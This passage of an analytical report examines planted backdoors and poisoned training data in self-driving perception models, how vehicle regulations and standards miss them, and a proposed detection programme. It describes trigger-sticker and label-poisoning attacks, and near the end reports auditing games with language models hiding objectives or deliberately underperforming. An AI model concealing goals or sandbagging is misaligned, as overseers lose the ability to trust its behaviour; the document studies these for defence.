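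Some newer methods disturb the network more before repairing it. SEAM, from another TrojAI team, first trains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ability to read signs and its response to the trigger. It then restores the model's sign reading by retraining it on a small set of correctly labelled images. Another method replaces the final layer with fixed random weights and retrains the rest. Reese and colleagues still conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

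Retraining from scratch on verified data is more reliable because it discards the old weights, but engineers still need to know how the flaw got in. If it came from a labelling contractor, the new model will learn it again unless they find the false labels, and checking a million images takes far longer than running a scanner. If someone added it during conversion, the same converter will add it to the retrained model. Engineers who have reconstructed the trigger can at least test for this by showing it to the finished model in the car.

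## What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

Carmakers have tools that can find some hidden triggers, but neither the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation nor US federal law explicitly requires them to use these tools. The UN regulation requires carmakers to assess cyber risks, reduce them and test the measures they take. The United States has no equivalent, but it restricts who may supply the software that connects cars to networks or drives them.

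### How a vehicle gets approved under UN Regulation 155

In the EU, the UK and many other countries, a carmaker can't sell a new model until an authority certifies that the model meets the rules, a process called type approval. UN Regulation 155 made cybersecurity part of this process. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from VicOne, which sells car security products.

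The authority assesses the carmaker first. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires the carmaker to have a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes and responsibilities for handling cyber risk from development until the last car of a given type leaves the road. The carmaker must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers, service providers and its own subsidiaries (paragraph 7.2.2.5). If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

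The authority then examines the vehicle type. The carmaker must have:

- identified and managed the risks that come from suppliers (7.3.2)
- found the vehicle's critical elements and carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment", covering every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and any other relevant risk (7.3.3)
- protected the vehicle with proportionate measures (7.3.4)
- done enough testing before approval to verify that those measures work (7.3.6).

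The authority checks the carmaker's documents (5.1.1) and tests a vehicle to confirm that the carmaker has implemented the measures it described (5.1.2). It tests only a sample of these measures, focusing on risks rated high in the risk assessment. It must refuse approval if the carmaker left a threat in Annex 5 out of the assessment or did too little testing.

Paragraph 7.3.6 requires carmakers to test their security measures, so how much it helps against a planted flaw depends on the risk assessment. A carmaker that lists backdoors as a risk and scans its models for them has to show that the scanning works, but one that never considered backdoors has no such measure to test. Approval also relies heavily on documents from the carmaker, which is a weakness if the carmaker itself planted the flaw, as Volkswagen did. However, the authority can demand confidential information and must refuse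 approval if it doesn't receive enough.

National authorities decide how to carry out these checks. Italy's criteria, published in Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), allow up to six days for reading the company's documents and five for visiting it. The vehicle assessment gets three days for documents, three for an on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. The team has three members, or two if one is qualified for two roles. The two days for repeating tests would be enough to run a scanner like ODSCAN, which takes a few minutes per model, but only if the carmaker handed over the model's weights.

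The Italian auditors score the carmaker 0, 1 or 2 on each of 14 requirements. To pass, it needs no zeros and an average of at least 1.7, which takes at least 24 of the 28 possible points. A carmaker could score 1 on four requirements, including supplier management and security testing, and still pass.

### What carmakers should ask of suppliers

WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, also publishes a document on how to interpret Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, WP.29 updated this document in June 2022 to match the final version of ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The Italian criteria follow the interpretation document and go much further on suppliers than the regulation does.

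A carmaker meets the supplier requirement if, among other things, it deeply understands its supply chain, including subcontractors, and considers each supplier's partnerships and nationality. It should also consider "supply chain subversion by capable and well-resourced attackers", which comes close to describing a planted flaw.

But the criteria also state that carmakers may find it difficult to impose requirements beyond their Tier 2 suppliers. A Tier 1 supplier sells directly to the carmaker, and a Tier 2 supplier sells to Tier 1. If a carmaker buys a camera system from one company, which buys the perception model from another, which hires a labelling firm, the labelling firm is at Tier 3. The dishonest contractor in the earlier example therefore works just beyond where the carmaker can easily enforce its rules. Volunteers who maintain an open-source package usually have no contract with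 anyone in the chain.

A carmaker fails the testing requirement if it takes a vendor's claims at face value or assumes its system is secure because no problems have come up. Millions of uneventful test miles would therefore not be enough on their own to defend a perception model. The criteria suggest several kinds of test, including penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and fuzzing. These suit ordinary code better than learned models, but the criteria allow other tests.

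### Annex 5

Annex 5 lists threats in numbered rows and gives at least one countermeasure for most of them. Five entries matter most for planted flaws.

| Row | Threat | Listed countermeasure | How it applies to a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 3.1 | Staff abuse their access to back-end servers | Controls on those servers against insiders | Covers the update server, but probably not the computers that train the model |
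| 12.3 | Someone alters software before an intact update process delivers it | Secure update procedures | Covers a tampered build, but the countermeasure protects a later step |
| 25.1 | Someone without authorization changes the settings of key functions, such as braking | Access control | Covers an edit to a controller's constants, but not poisoned recordings that an authorized engineer uses in good faith |
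| 27.1 | Hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack" | Best practice in development | The closest description of a planted flaw |
| 28.1 | Software bugs | Best practice in development, plus "Cybersecurity testing with adequate coverage" | Covers a deliberate weakness disguised as a bug |

Rows 27.1 and 28.1 seem to be the wrong way round. Deliberate flaws are harder to find than accidental ones, yet only row 28.1, on bugs, lists testing. The Official Journal of the European Union shows the same difference, so it isn't a copying error. There, row 27.1 has its own entry without the line on testing, which starts at row 28.1 and appears to extend to the next two rows, on leftover developer passwords and open network ports.

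The regulation does not let carmakers skip tests for deliberate flaws. Paragraph 7.3.6 requires testing of all security measures, whichever row of Annex 5 they address. Under paragraph 7.3.4, a carmaker must use another countermeasure if the listed one isn't sufficient. Best practice in development also normally includes testing. But a carmaker using Annex 5 as a checklist could write "best practice" beside row 27.1 and go to the next row. An authority that wanted more would have to argue that best practice was insufficient, whereas for bugs it could cite the regulation's text.

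"Adequate coverage" is also undefined. A carmaker might reasonably interpret it as code coverage, which does not show whether a neural network contains a backdoor.

The secure update procedures in row 12.3 come too late in a case like Ultralytics, where attackers altered the software before its release.

Annex 5 doesn't mention training data, labels, learned models, or objects placed beside the road to mislead a camera. The nearest entry is row 32.1, on physical manipulation, which includes interfering with what a sensor measures. Its example is a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor, and the matching list of countermeasures covers only unauthorized hardware added to the vehicle. But the risk assessment must also include "any other relevant risk", and with so much published research on backdoors in perception models, a carmaker would struggle to argue that poisoned models are irrelevant.

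### Rating a planted flaw with ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk. Carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard published in 2021. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard's contents closely match the regulation.

The standard covers the whole life of a vehicle, starting with contracts. A carmaker evaluates a supplier's ability to do secure work, and the two then sign an agreement on who analyses threats, who tests, what information they share and who responds when someone finds a vulnerability. A carmaker could use this agreement to demand a perception model's weights and a record of its training data, but the standard leaves that choice to the parties.

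In the threat analysis, engineers list what needs protecting, describe how an attacker could damage it, rate the harm, trace the attack paths and rate how feasible each one is. They combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, accept or share the risk (for example, through insurance).

An annex to the standard gives one way to rate an attack's feasibility, by adding up points for five kinds of difficulty. A higher total means a harder attack. The following example rates the stop-sign backdoor, planted by altering training data, for two attackers. The outsider is a criminal group with no access to the developer's systems, and the insider is an engineer who prepares the training data. The point scales come from the standard, but the levels chosen for each attacker are illustrative.

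| Difficulty | Outsider | Points | Insider | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months | 17 | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Several experts, in break-ins and machine learning | 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential | 7 | Already has it | 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **36** | | **11** |

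A total of 25 or more means very low feasibility, 20 to 24 low, 14 to 19 medium, and 13 or less high. The outsider's attack therefore has very low feasibility, and the insider's has high feasibility. The harm is severe in both cases because someone could die. In the standard's example matrix, the outsider's attack has a risk of 2 and the insider's has the maximum of 5.

The result also depends on judgements that reasonable engineers could make differently. If they score knowledge by how closely the company guards the information, the insider also gets 7 points for knowledge. The insider's total then rises to 18, which is medium feasibility, and the risk falls to 4. If the outsider needs only a week, the outsider's total falls to 20, which is low feasibility, and the risk rises to 3. A week is plausible, since TeamPCP compromised several software projects in little more than a week, although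 it stole credentials and didn't poison a model.

A carmaker that considered only outsiders might accept a risk rated 2 and do nothing more. The authority would probably not test for the flaw either, because it focuses its sample tests on high-rated risks. The carmaker's choice of which attackers to consider therefore affects both its own tests and the authority's.

The standard also offers a simpler method that rates feasibility by how the attacker reaches the target. It rates network attacks as most feasible and attacks that need physical access as least feasible. For the stop-sign backdoor, the rating should be based on planting the flaw, which is harder than placing the sticker. An assessor who considers only the sticker could give the backdoor the lowest rating, because someone has to stand at the roadside.

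In the standard's guidance, harm to safety gets the top rating as soon as one person could suffer life-threatening injuries, so a backdoor that can crash one car gets the same safety rating as a date trigger that can crash a whole fleet. A carmaker can record the wider damage under financial or operational harm, but doing so can't raise a safety rating that is already at its maximum.

After the design work, engineers verify that the software meets its security specification. The stop-sign backdoor would probably pass, since a specification rarely lists the stickers that a sign reader must ignore. The standard also recommends testing to minimize unidentified weaknesses, with methods such as fuzzing and penetration testing, and a carmaker that skips this testing has to explain why. The standard requires companies to control the tools that can affect security. That should include the program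 that converts a trained model for the car's chip, where an attacker could add a hidden branch.

### Safety standards

Carmakers also follow safety standards, which focus on accidental failures.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, whether from random chip failures or design mistakes. It requires safety teams to exchange information with cybersecurity teams but contains no method for analysing attacks. It can still help against planted flaws, because engineers rate a hazard such as "the car fails to brake for an obstacle" whatever its cause. If the rating leads them to add an emergency brake with its own sensor and separately developed software, the brake may also stop a car with a poisoned perception model. However, a safety engineer who treats the camera and lidar networks as independent may overlook that poisoned labels can make both fail together.

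ISO 21448 covers cases in which nothing has malfunctioned but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. Engineers using it look for "triggering conditions" that lead to dangerous behaviour, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. This search might find a model that ignores cars with luggage on the roof, but it would rarely include a backdoor trigger such as a sticker with a secret pattern, because engineers choose conditions that they expect in real traffic. Attacks are covered by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

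ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both safety standards to artificial intelligence. It is the most relevant of the three because it requires engineers to specify, check and maintain training data. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but has no separate category for sabotage. The data checks could still catch a label that a saboteur changed, because the label is wrong, but they will catch fewer if they only look for a high error rate. In the earlier example, rechecking 2% of a million labels found about four of the 200 that the contractor had altered, mixed in with about 200 honest mistakes.

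Both the safety team and the security team can therefore miss a poisoned perception model. The safety team has methods for checking datasets and learned models but treats attacks as the job of the security team, whose methods for analysing them were designed mainly around networks, devices and ordinary code. ISO 26262 requires the two teams to communicate, which could solve this if someone raises the issue of model poisoning.

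### Updates and newer UN rules

UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to have a second, separately certified management system for software updates and to record which software version each vehicle type runs. The carmaker must also assess whether an update affects any system that an authority has approved. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the car must be left in a safe state.

Two of its requirements go beyond Annex 5. Carmakers must protect updates from manipulation before the update process begins, a stage that the countermeasure in row 12.3 omits. They must also have appropriate processes for verifying the software's functions and code. An authority could use the second requirement to ask how a carmaker checks a new perception model for tampering, but the word "appropriate" gives the carmaker wide discretion.

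Retrained models may get little outside scrutiny. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the required documents. A new perception model that reads signs slightly better may not appear to affect either. Even if someone has poisoned its training data, ordinary tests will still show the improvement, so the carmaker will have no reason to think the update isn't routine.

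Countries are still amending Regulation 155 and its interpretation document, mostly on subjects other than training data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) lists a British proposal of 29 June about vehicles that another company has modified. At a meeting in May, experts considered whether the same authority should issue both the company's certificate and the vehicle approvals. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal from that meeting to exempt ordinary household or business equipment that draws only power from the vehicle.

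The UN's rules on automated driving rely on Regulation 155 for security. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets a carmaker show that attacks won't impair the system by complying with Regulation 155, so any gap in Regulation 155 carries over to Regulation 157. The UN working party on automated vehicles has also drafted broader rules built around a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. How well these rules guard against planted flaws would depend largely on whether authorities expect the safety case to address sabotage.

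Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures against training-data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components in high-risk AI systems. The Act's requirements don't apply directly to cars that go through EU type approval. The European Commission only has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

### Voluntary guidance and recalls in the United States

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards covers cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes voluntary advice, which it last updated in 2022 as *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*.

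In some respects, this advice is closer to the problem than Regulation 155. It recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs and inputs that cause machine-learning systems to detect things that aren't there. It also recommends penetration tests by people who did not develop the product and have a strong incentive to find vulnerabilities. But altered signs also threaten clean models, and the advice doesn't include a search for planted triggers. Manufacturers are also not legally required to follow the advice.

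NHTSA has more power after something goes wrong. It can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not the defect was intentional. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. A backdoor triggered by a sticker would almost certainly qualify as a defect, but NHTSA could order a recall only after someone discovered the backdoor.

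### The connected-vehicle rule

The strictest US requirement is the Commerce Department's Connected Vehicle Rule, finalized in January 2025 on national security grounds. It restricts software with links to China or Russia from model year 2027 and the related hardware from model year 2030. The rule covers hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, as well as software for systems that can do all the driving. Driver assistance that needs constant human supervision doesn't count as an automated driving system under the rule. Carmakers owned or controlled from China or Russia can't sell connected cars with the covered systems in the United States without special authorization.

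The rule exempts firmware that directly controls a hardware device and open-source software that nobody has modified for private use. It also allows software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese- or Russian-linked company changes it afterwards. These exemptions make the rule easier to follow, but older software can still contain a planted flaw, and the xz backdoor was planted in open-source software.

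Polestar, a Swedish electric carmaker mostly owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely and its chairman, was the most prominent company to be refused authorization. *Polestar says the Commerce Department is banning US sales of its cars* (Isidore, 2026) reported on 25 June that the company would have to stop selling new models in the United States from model year 2027. None of the cars it sold there came from China. Volvo, which Geely also owns, had received authorization in May.

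Two months later, Polestar still had no explanation, according to Kothari's *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*. In a letter to dealers, the company argued that its Polestar 3 was essentially the same car as Volvo's EX90, with the same software stack and built on the same production line in South Carolina. If so, the department can't have treated the companies differently because of the code in the cars.

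Polestar has an interest in making that argument, and there may be other explanations. Sweden's trade minister said he had worked closely with Volvo to help it meet the requirements, and that Polestar hadn't asked for the same help. Polestar also chose not to appeal. A dealer in New Jersey alleges that the company had spent two years planning to leave the country and used the decision as a pretext. Without the department's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it found a problem with Polestar's software, its ownership or its application.

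### Waymo's Chinese-built robotaxis

Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, is a van built in China by Zeekr, another Geely brand. Waymo may import about 5,100 of the vans by the end of 2026, according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *Google की रोबोटैक्सी पर अमेरिका में मचा बवाल*. The vans already carry passengers in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix.

Waymo says the vans comply with the rule because they arrive without connectivity hardware or self-driving sensors. It installs its own equipment and software in Arizona, and says Zeekr receives no passenger data, source code or AI models. If this is true, Zeekr has no direct way to plant a flaw in Waymo's perception model.

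The dispute is mainly about the rest of the van. The Blaze's *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026), an opinion column, asks who independently verifies the underlying electronics, including the brake and battery controllers. The question is fair because Waymo's software can request full braking, but a controller supplied with the van has to carry out the request. A flaw in that controller would bypass Waymo's protections for its own code. If the controller runs only firmware and has no connection to outside networks, the Commerce Department's rule probably doesn't cover it.

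Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser quoted by Jagran, said she would have to inspect a van herself to know whether Waymo's account was true, and that hidden sensors could be sending data to China. She didn't report finding such a sensor. Waymo rejected the concern and said it tests its vehicles' security, but didn't say what it tested.

Senators had already questioned Waymo about its Chinese partnerships at a February hearing, described in SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has since warned that hidden malware could suddenly stop thousands of vehicles or turn them into weapons. This scenario resembles the date trigger discussed earlier and is technically plausible if an attacker can reach every van's brakes or power supply, but Jagran reports no evidence that anyone has planted such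 code.

### The bill in Congress

The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026 would extend the restrictions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in July, according to Reason's *A Bill To Crack Down on Chinese Cars Could Shut Mercedes-Benz Out* (2026). The bill would block cars built in China even if they ran American software, and it would also cover Iran and North Korea. Jagran reports that Waymo would have until 2030 to comply.

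The committee's version banned cars from any manufacturer with more than 15% Chinese ownership. Mercedes-Benz would be over the limit because two Chinese shareholders each own just under 10% of it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, called the wording too broad. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese spying campaign through cars and that the real purpose is to protect American carmakers and unions. The argument about evidence is weaker for sabotage, because a planted flaw may leave no evidence until someone uses it. But lawmakers can't cite the lack of evidence as a sign of danger either.

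Shaikh reports in *US Could Ban China-Linked Connected Cars as Bipartisan Push Gathers Steam* that by late November, negotiators were revising the bill so that it wouldn't exclude European brands with large but passive Chinese shareholders. They had also replaced broad restrictions on batteries with rules on battery management systems. The Senate might vote in December. The main carmakers' association said it was "very supportive".

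### Who supplied the code, and what the code does

The Commerce Department's rule and the bill mostly regulate who supplies a vehicle or its software. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to manage the risks in the vehicle, whoever the supplier is. The table shows how both approaches apply to the same cases, assuming the vehicle is sold in both the United States and Europe.

| Case | US connected-vehicle rule | UN Regulation 155 |
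|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company supplies harmless self-driving software | Prohibited without authorization | Allowed if the carmaker manages the risk |
| An engineer at an American company poisons its perception model | No restriction | The risk assessment should cover it, but Annex 5 links insiders only to back-end servers |
| A labelling firm in China poisons images for an American developer | Unclear, because labels aren't software | A supplier risk, possibly beyond Tier 2 |
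| A stranger plants a backdoor in an open-source package | Exempt unless someone has modified the package for private use | A supplier risk, and covered by row 27.1 |
| A brake controller from a Chinese supplier contains a hidden function | Probably exempt if it is only firmware | Covered by row 27.1 |

Restricting suppliers makes it harder for a government to get a hidden function into the software by pressuring a company that helps build it. Officials can also check a supplier's ownership in company records, whereas no test can show that a large neural network is free of backdoors. A supplier rule is therefore most useful against a state with plenty of time and expert help, which is the attacker hardest to catch by testing.

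A ban on Chinese suppliers does little to protect against anyone else. It would not have stopped Volkswagen's emissions software, which came from two German companies, or the kill switch that Davis Lu planted as an employee in the United States. A ban can also remove a supplier whose products are harmless, without giving the carmaker any information about their replacements.

Ruter, the Oslo transport operator, tested a Chinese bus and a Dutch bus side by side. It could use the results in its next contracts without first deciding whether it trusted either manufacturer.

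## The argument for security testing of driving software, premise by premise

The argument for searching all driving software for planted flaws, whoever supplied it, has five premises:

1. Someone with access to the software could have a motive to plant a flaw.
2. The harm could be large.
3. Present tests and rules would probably miss the flaw.
4. A dedicated search would find some flaws or deter some attackers.
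5. Cheaper measures do not suffice.

A planted flaw could plausibly cause large harm, because in *BADControl* a simulated car with altered cruise control crashed every time the attacker manoeuvred hard, and one software release can put the same flaw in a whole fleet. Present tests and rules would probably miss such a flaw. Testers rarely hit on a secret trigger by chance, and Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155 lists testing against accidental bugs but not against software built to enable an attack. It is less clear whether anyone would want to plant a flaw, whether a search would find it, and whether a cheaper measure would be enough.

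### Easier ways to attack a car

An attacker can usually do harm in easier ways than planting a flaw. Someone willing to put a trigger sticker on a stop sign could remove the sign instead, which would also endanger human drivers. A remote attacker can start with the phone apps and cloud services that connect to modern cars.

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*. External applications, including phone apps, websites and cloud services, made up the largest share, 36.2%, and software built into the vehicle made up 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The external share has nearly tripled since an earlier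 period, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Many of the weaknesses were well-known web problems, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a form or web address.

These are reported weaknesses, not attacks. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 automotive vulnerabilities from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, stressed that not every reported flaw gives access to driving controls. The study can't show how often attackers plant flaws, because a planted flaw enters a public database only after someone finds it.

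Competitions on real cars support the objection more strongly. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, collected 649 vulnerabilities that testers had exploited and the researchers had confirmed on vehicles. Most came from eight competitions in China, which covered 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Each competition lasted about 15 days, and the competitors received no technical documentation. Almost half of the 649 (49.5%) were outside the vehicle, mostly in cloud platforms, and none were in sensors. Weak passwords accounted for 75 of the vulnerabilities.

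The attacker behind xz worked for more than two years to plant one backdoor. An attacker who could get what they wanted from a weak password in two weeks would have little reason to work that long. However, the competitors could hardly have found a backdoor in a perception model, because they did not have the models' weights. The researchers also excluded some types of vulnerability specific to autonomous-vehicle components.

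### The value of a flaw that waits

For an attacker, a planted flaw has some advantages over a weak password. Only the planter knows a backdoor's trigger, whereas other people can find a weak password, and the manufacturer will then fix it. The planter can also use the trigger without connecting to the car, so no server records a login, and the resulting crash may look like an ordinary perception error. A government that wants to be able to disrupt another country's transport in a future crisis might spend years planting such a flaw.

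For insiders, planting a flaw may itself be the easiest route, because they can change labels or controller settings during normal work.

Dormant flaws may not last, however. If a carmaker retrains its perception model four times a year, and each retraining has a 20% chance of removing the backdoor, the chance that the backdoor still works after two years is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A flaw in the training data would last longer, because each new model would learn it again. Even so, someone who planted a flaw and no longer has access can't easily check whether it is still there, so it is a poor basis for a plan that has to work on a particular day.

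| Possible planter | Possible aim | Closest documented case | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Disrupt transport in a crisis | The xz attack, for its patience | That a government would choose driving software over power grids or phone networks |
| A resentful employee | Revenge | Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton | That the employee would risk killing strangers |
| A criminal group | Ransom | TeamPCP's theft of passwords and keys | That planting a flaw would pay better than theft |
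| A manufacturer | Profit | Volkswagen's emissions software | That a manufacturer would gain from a flaw that causes crashes |

The documented cases show that people hide functions in software for money and revenge, and that at least one attacker spent years gaining access. Nobody in these cases planted a flaw in a perception model or tried to cause a crash. The motive is therefore plausible, especially for governments and insiders, but nobody has the evidence to say how likely an attempt is. Deniability would make successful attacks hard to count, which adds to the uncertainty. It has no value to a criminal who wants a ransom, because the criminal has to tell the victim about the flaw.

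### What a search programme would do

Dede and colleagues recommend systematic security validation of AI models and data in their 2021 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They argue that one assessment during development is not enough, because new data and updates change how a model behaves. They want companies to check throughout a model's life that nobody has maliciously altered its data and that updates don't add vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that backdoors in pretrained models are hard to find. Their recommendations are general, so a company would still have to decide who does the checks and how to tell whether the checks work.

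For example, a team of about 15 people could search each release for planted flaws. It would need specialists in vehicles, machine learning and security, a combination Dede and colleagues also recommend. The team would report to the board or an outside body rather than to the head of development, who might have to delay a release because of its findings. It would have access to the model's weights, the data records and the build logs.

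The team would begin with a threat model, a written list of possible attackers, what they can reach and what they might want. Two of Dede and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios belong in it. In one, a carmaker's employee or an intruder sends out an update that makes cars fail to recognize pedestrians. In the other, an outsider puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop for the signs and report an anomaly, and a human operator teaches the model not to stop for them. After the next update, the attacker uses a sticker to turn the T on a real stop sign into an H so that cars won't stop for it.

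The SHOP scenario requires no access to the company's systems, so a team that considered only insiders and suppliers would miss it. It works only if an operator accepts the correction and the model learns to ignore SHOP signs without anyone checking altered stop signs. Dede and colleagues say a robust check of reported anomalies could easily detect the attack.

With the data records, the team can look for patterns that spot checks miss. A second model, trained on separately labelled data, could flag every image where its prediction differs from the label, and the team would then group these images by the account that made the label. Honest mistakes should be spread over many accounts and types of sign, whereas the dishonest contractor's 200 labels would all be the same mistake from the same account. This works only if the labelling firm records who made each label and the contractor doesn't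 share accounts.

The team would use the build logs to check that the model in the update came from the approved data and weights. It would also inspect the model for backdoors with methods such as trigger reconstruction. The inspection would use the same settings as the car, since some backdoors stay inactive under other settings.

After each update, the team would run differential tests, in which the old and new releases process the same recorded drives. If the releases disagreed on 3,000 of a million road signs, the team would check whether those signs had something unexpected in common, such as a yellow sticker. Because a secret trigger will rarely appear in the recordings, the team would also add candidate triggers to them, including ordinary stickers, luggage on car roofs and patches from model inspection. Dede and colleagues suggest checking the same situation before and after an update,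 though mainly to see whether the software can make decisions faster.

Comparing a release with its predecessor can miss a flaw that both contain, because both may produce the same wrong output. The first release therefore needs a more thorough search, and the team should keep comparing later releases with an independently trained model as well as with their predecessors.

### Exercises with harmless planted flaws

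If a search team finds nothing, the software may be clean, or the team may be bad at searching. The company can test how well the team searches by having a second team plant flaws for it to find.

For example, the planting team could make 40 copies of the perception model and put a backdoor in 20 of them. To keep the flaws harmless, it could have the triggers change the label of a litter bin instead of a stop sign, and keep the copies out of cars. It would also record each flaw's trigger and the altered files in a sealed register. Before any real release, someone outside both teams would test the finished model on every registered trigger, in case a backdoored copy had got into the build.

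The search team would not know how many copies had backdoors. If it found 12 of the 20, its measured detection rate would be 60%, but with so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39 to 78%. Finding 60 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50 to 69%. The clean copies are needed to measure false alarms, since a team could find every backdoor by calling every model suspicious.

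Other exercises could test the company's procedures as well as its scanners. The planting team might put 200 false labels into a copy of the training set, or ask an engineer to submit a harmless but unauthorized change to a test build. These exercises would show whether data checks and reviewers catch the labels or the change before the model reaches the search team.

TrojAI used a similar division of work. NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and two other organisations built the test sets and analysed the results, while separate teams developed the scanners, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. The best scanners scored well on object detectors, which is the main evidence that a search would find some flaws, although TrojAI did not test the scanners inside a carmaker's development process.

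AI developers have run similar exercises, called auditing games, on language models. In one from 2025, a team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, and four other teams tried to find the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the team that failed had no access to the training data. Four teams are too few to establish that this access made the difference, and language models differ from sign detectors, but the result supports giving the search team the data records.

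*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It used ten models and one search team, too few to estimate a detection rate. Some methods showed promise only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming. By the paper's own account, this is not strong evidence that those methods would have worked during the game. A carmaker should therefore count only what its search team reports before the planting team opens the register.

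The planted flaws also have to be difficult to find. *AuditBench* notes that models that readily admit their hidden behaviour are very easy to detect and poor stand-ins for models that conceal it. If the planting team used only large coloured squares, the search team's detection rate would be high but would be little evidence that it could catch a careful attacker. The company could avoid this by rewarding the planting team for each flaw the search team misses.

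A programme might deter attackers, but this is more speculative. An employee who knows that the records link each label to an account may decide not to take the risk. A foreign intelligence service might lose little if someone found its flaw, particularly if the flaw looked like a mistake. No study cited here measures deterrence in driving software, so the case for a programme should rest on the flaws it can find.

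### Who the cheaper measures would stop

Carmakers can also exclude suppliers, control what employees can change, check where files came from, or add an independent system that limits the harm. The table compares these with a dedicated search.

| Measure | A government that controls a supplier | An intruder in the build system | One dishonest employee or labeller | The manufacturer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
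| Excluding suppliers | Stops it if the supplier is on the list | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if its own country is on the list |
| Staff controls | Little effect | Help if the intruder has only one employee's account | Stop many attempts, if the rules also cover data | No effect |
| Provenance checks | Little effect, because the supplier signs its own work | Catch a swapped file but not a hijacked build | Record who made the change | No effect |
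| Independent redundancy | Limits the harm if the government controls only one system | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Little protection, because the manufacturer controls both systems |
| Dedicated search | Finds some flaws | Finds some flaws | Finds some flaws | Useful only if the team reports to an outsider |

Excluding suppliers, as the US connected-vehicle rule does, protects mainly against flaws planted by governments, and replacing a good supplier may be expensive. Staff controls cover more of the people likely to plant a flaw, but a carmaker can't easily enforce them at a labelling firm three contracts away.

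Provenance checks can't show whether someone falsified the labels. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) explains that companies use software inventories to look for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Those searches don't cover secret vulnerabilities. The search team still needs provenance records to trace a suspicious label or file.

Independent redundancy, such as a separate emergency brake, is the strongest alternative to searching for planted flaws because it can limit the harm no matter who planted them. But a brake can't prevent a flaw from diverting a car or stopping a whole fleet, and it is cheap only if the car already has it for ordinary safety reasons. If a second radar and its computer cost $100 per car, fitting them to a million cars a year would cost $100 million annually.

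Cheaper measures therefore don't cover every attacker, but a carmaker should usually adopt staff controls and provenance records first. They also protect against ordinary mistakes and break-ins, and without them a search for planted flaws would have little to examine beyond the model. A dedicated search adds the most protection against flaws that enter through poisoned data or a trusted supplier's model, where the other measures are weakest.

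### When a programme would pay for itself

Suppose a programme costs $5 million a year and stops 30% of attempts, and each attempt would otherwise cause a loss of $5 billion. These figures are illustrative. If C is the yearly cost, s is the share of attempts that the programme stops and L is the loss from each attempt, the programme pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attempt, p, satisfies

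p > C / (s × L)

Here that is 5 million / (0.3 × 5 billion), or about 0.33%, so an attempt would have to occur more often than once every 300 years on average.

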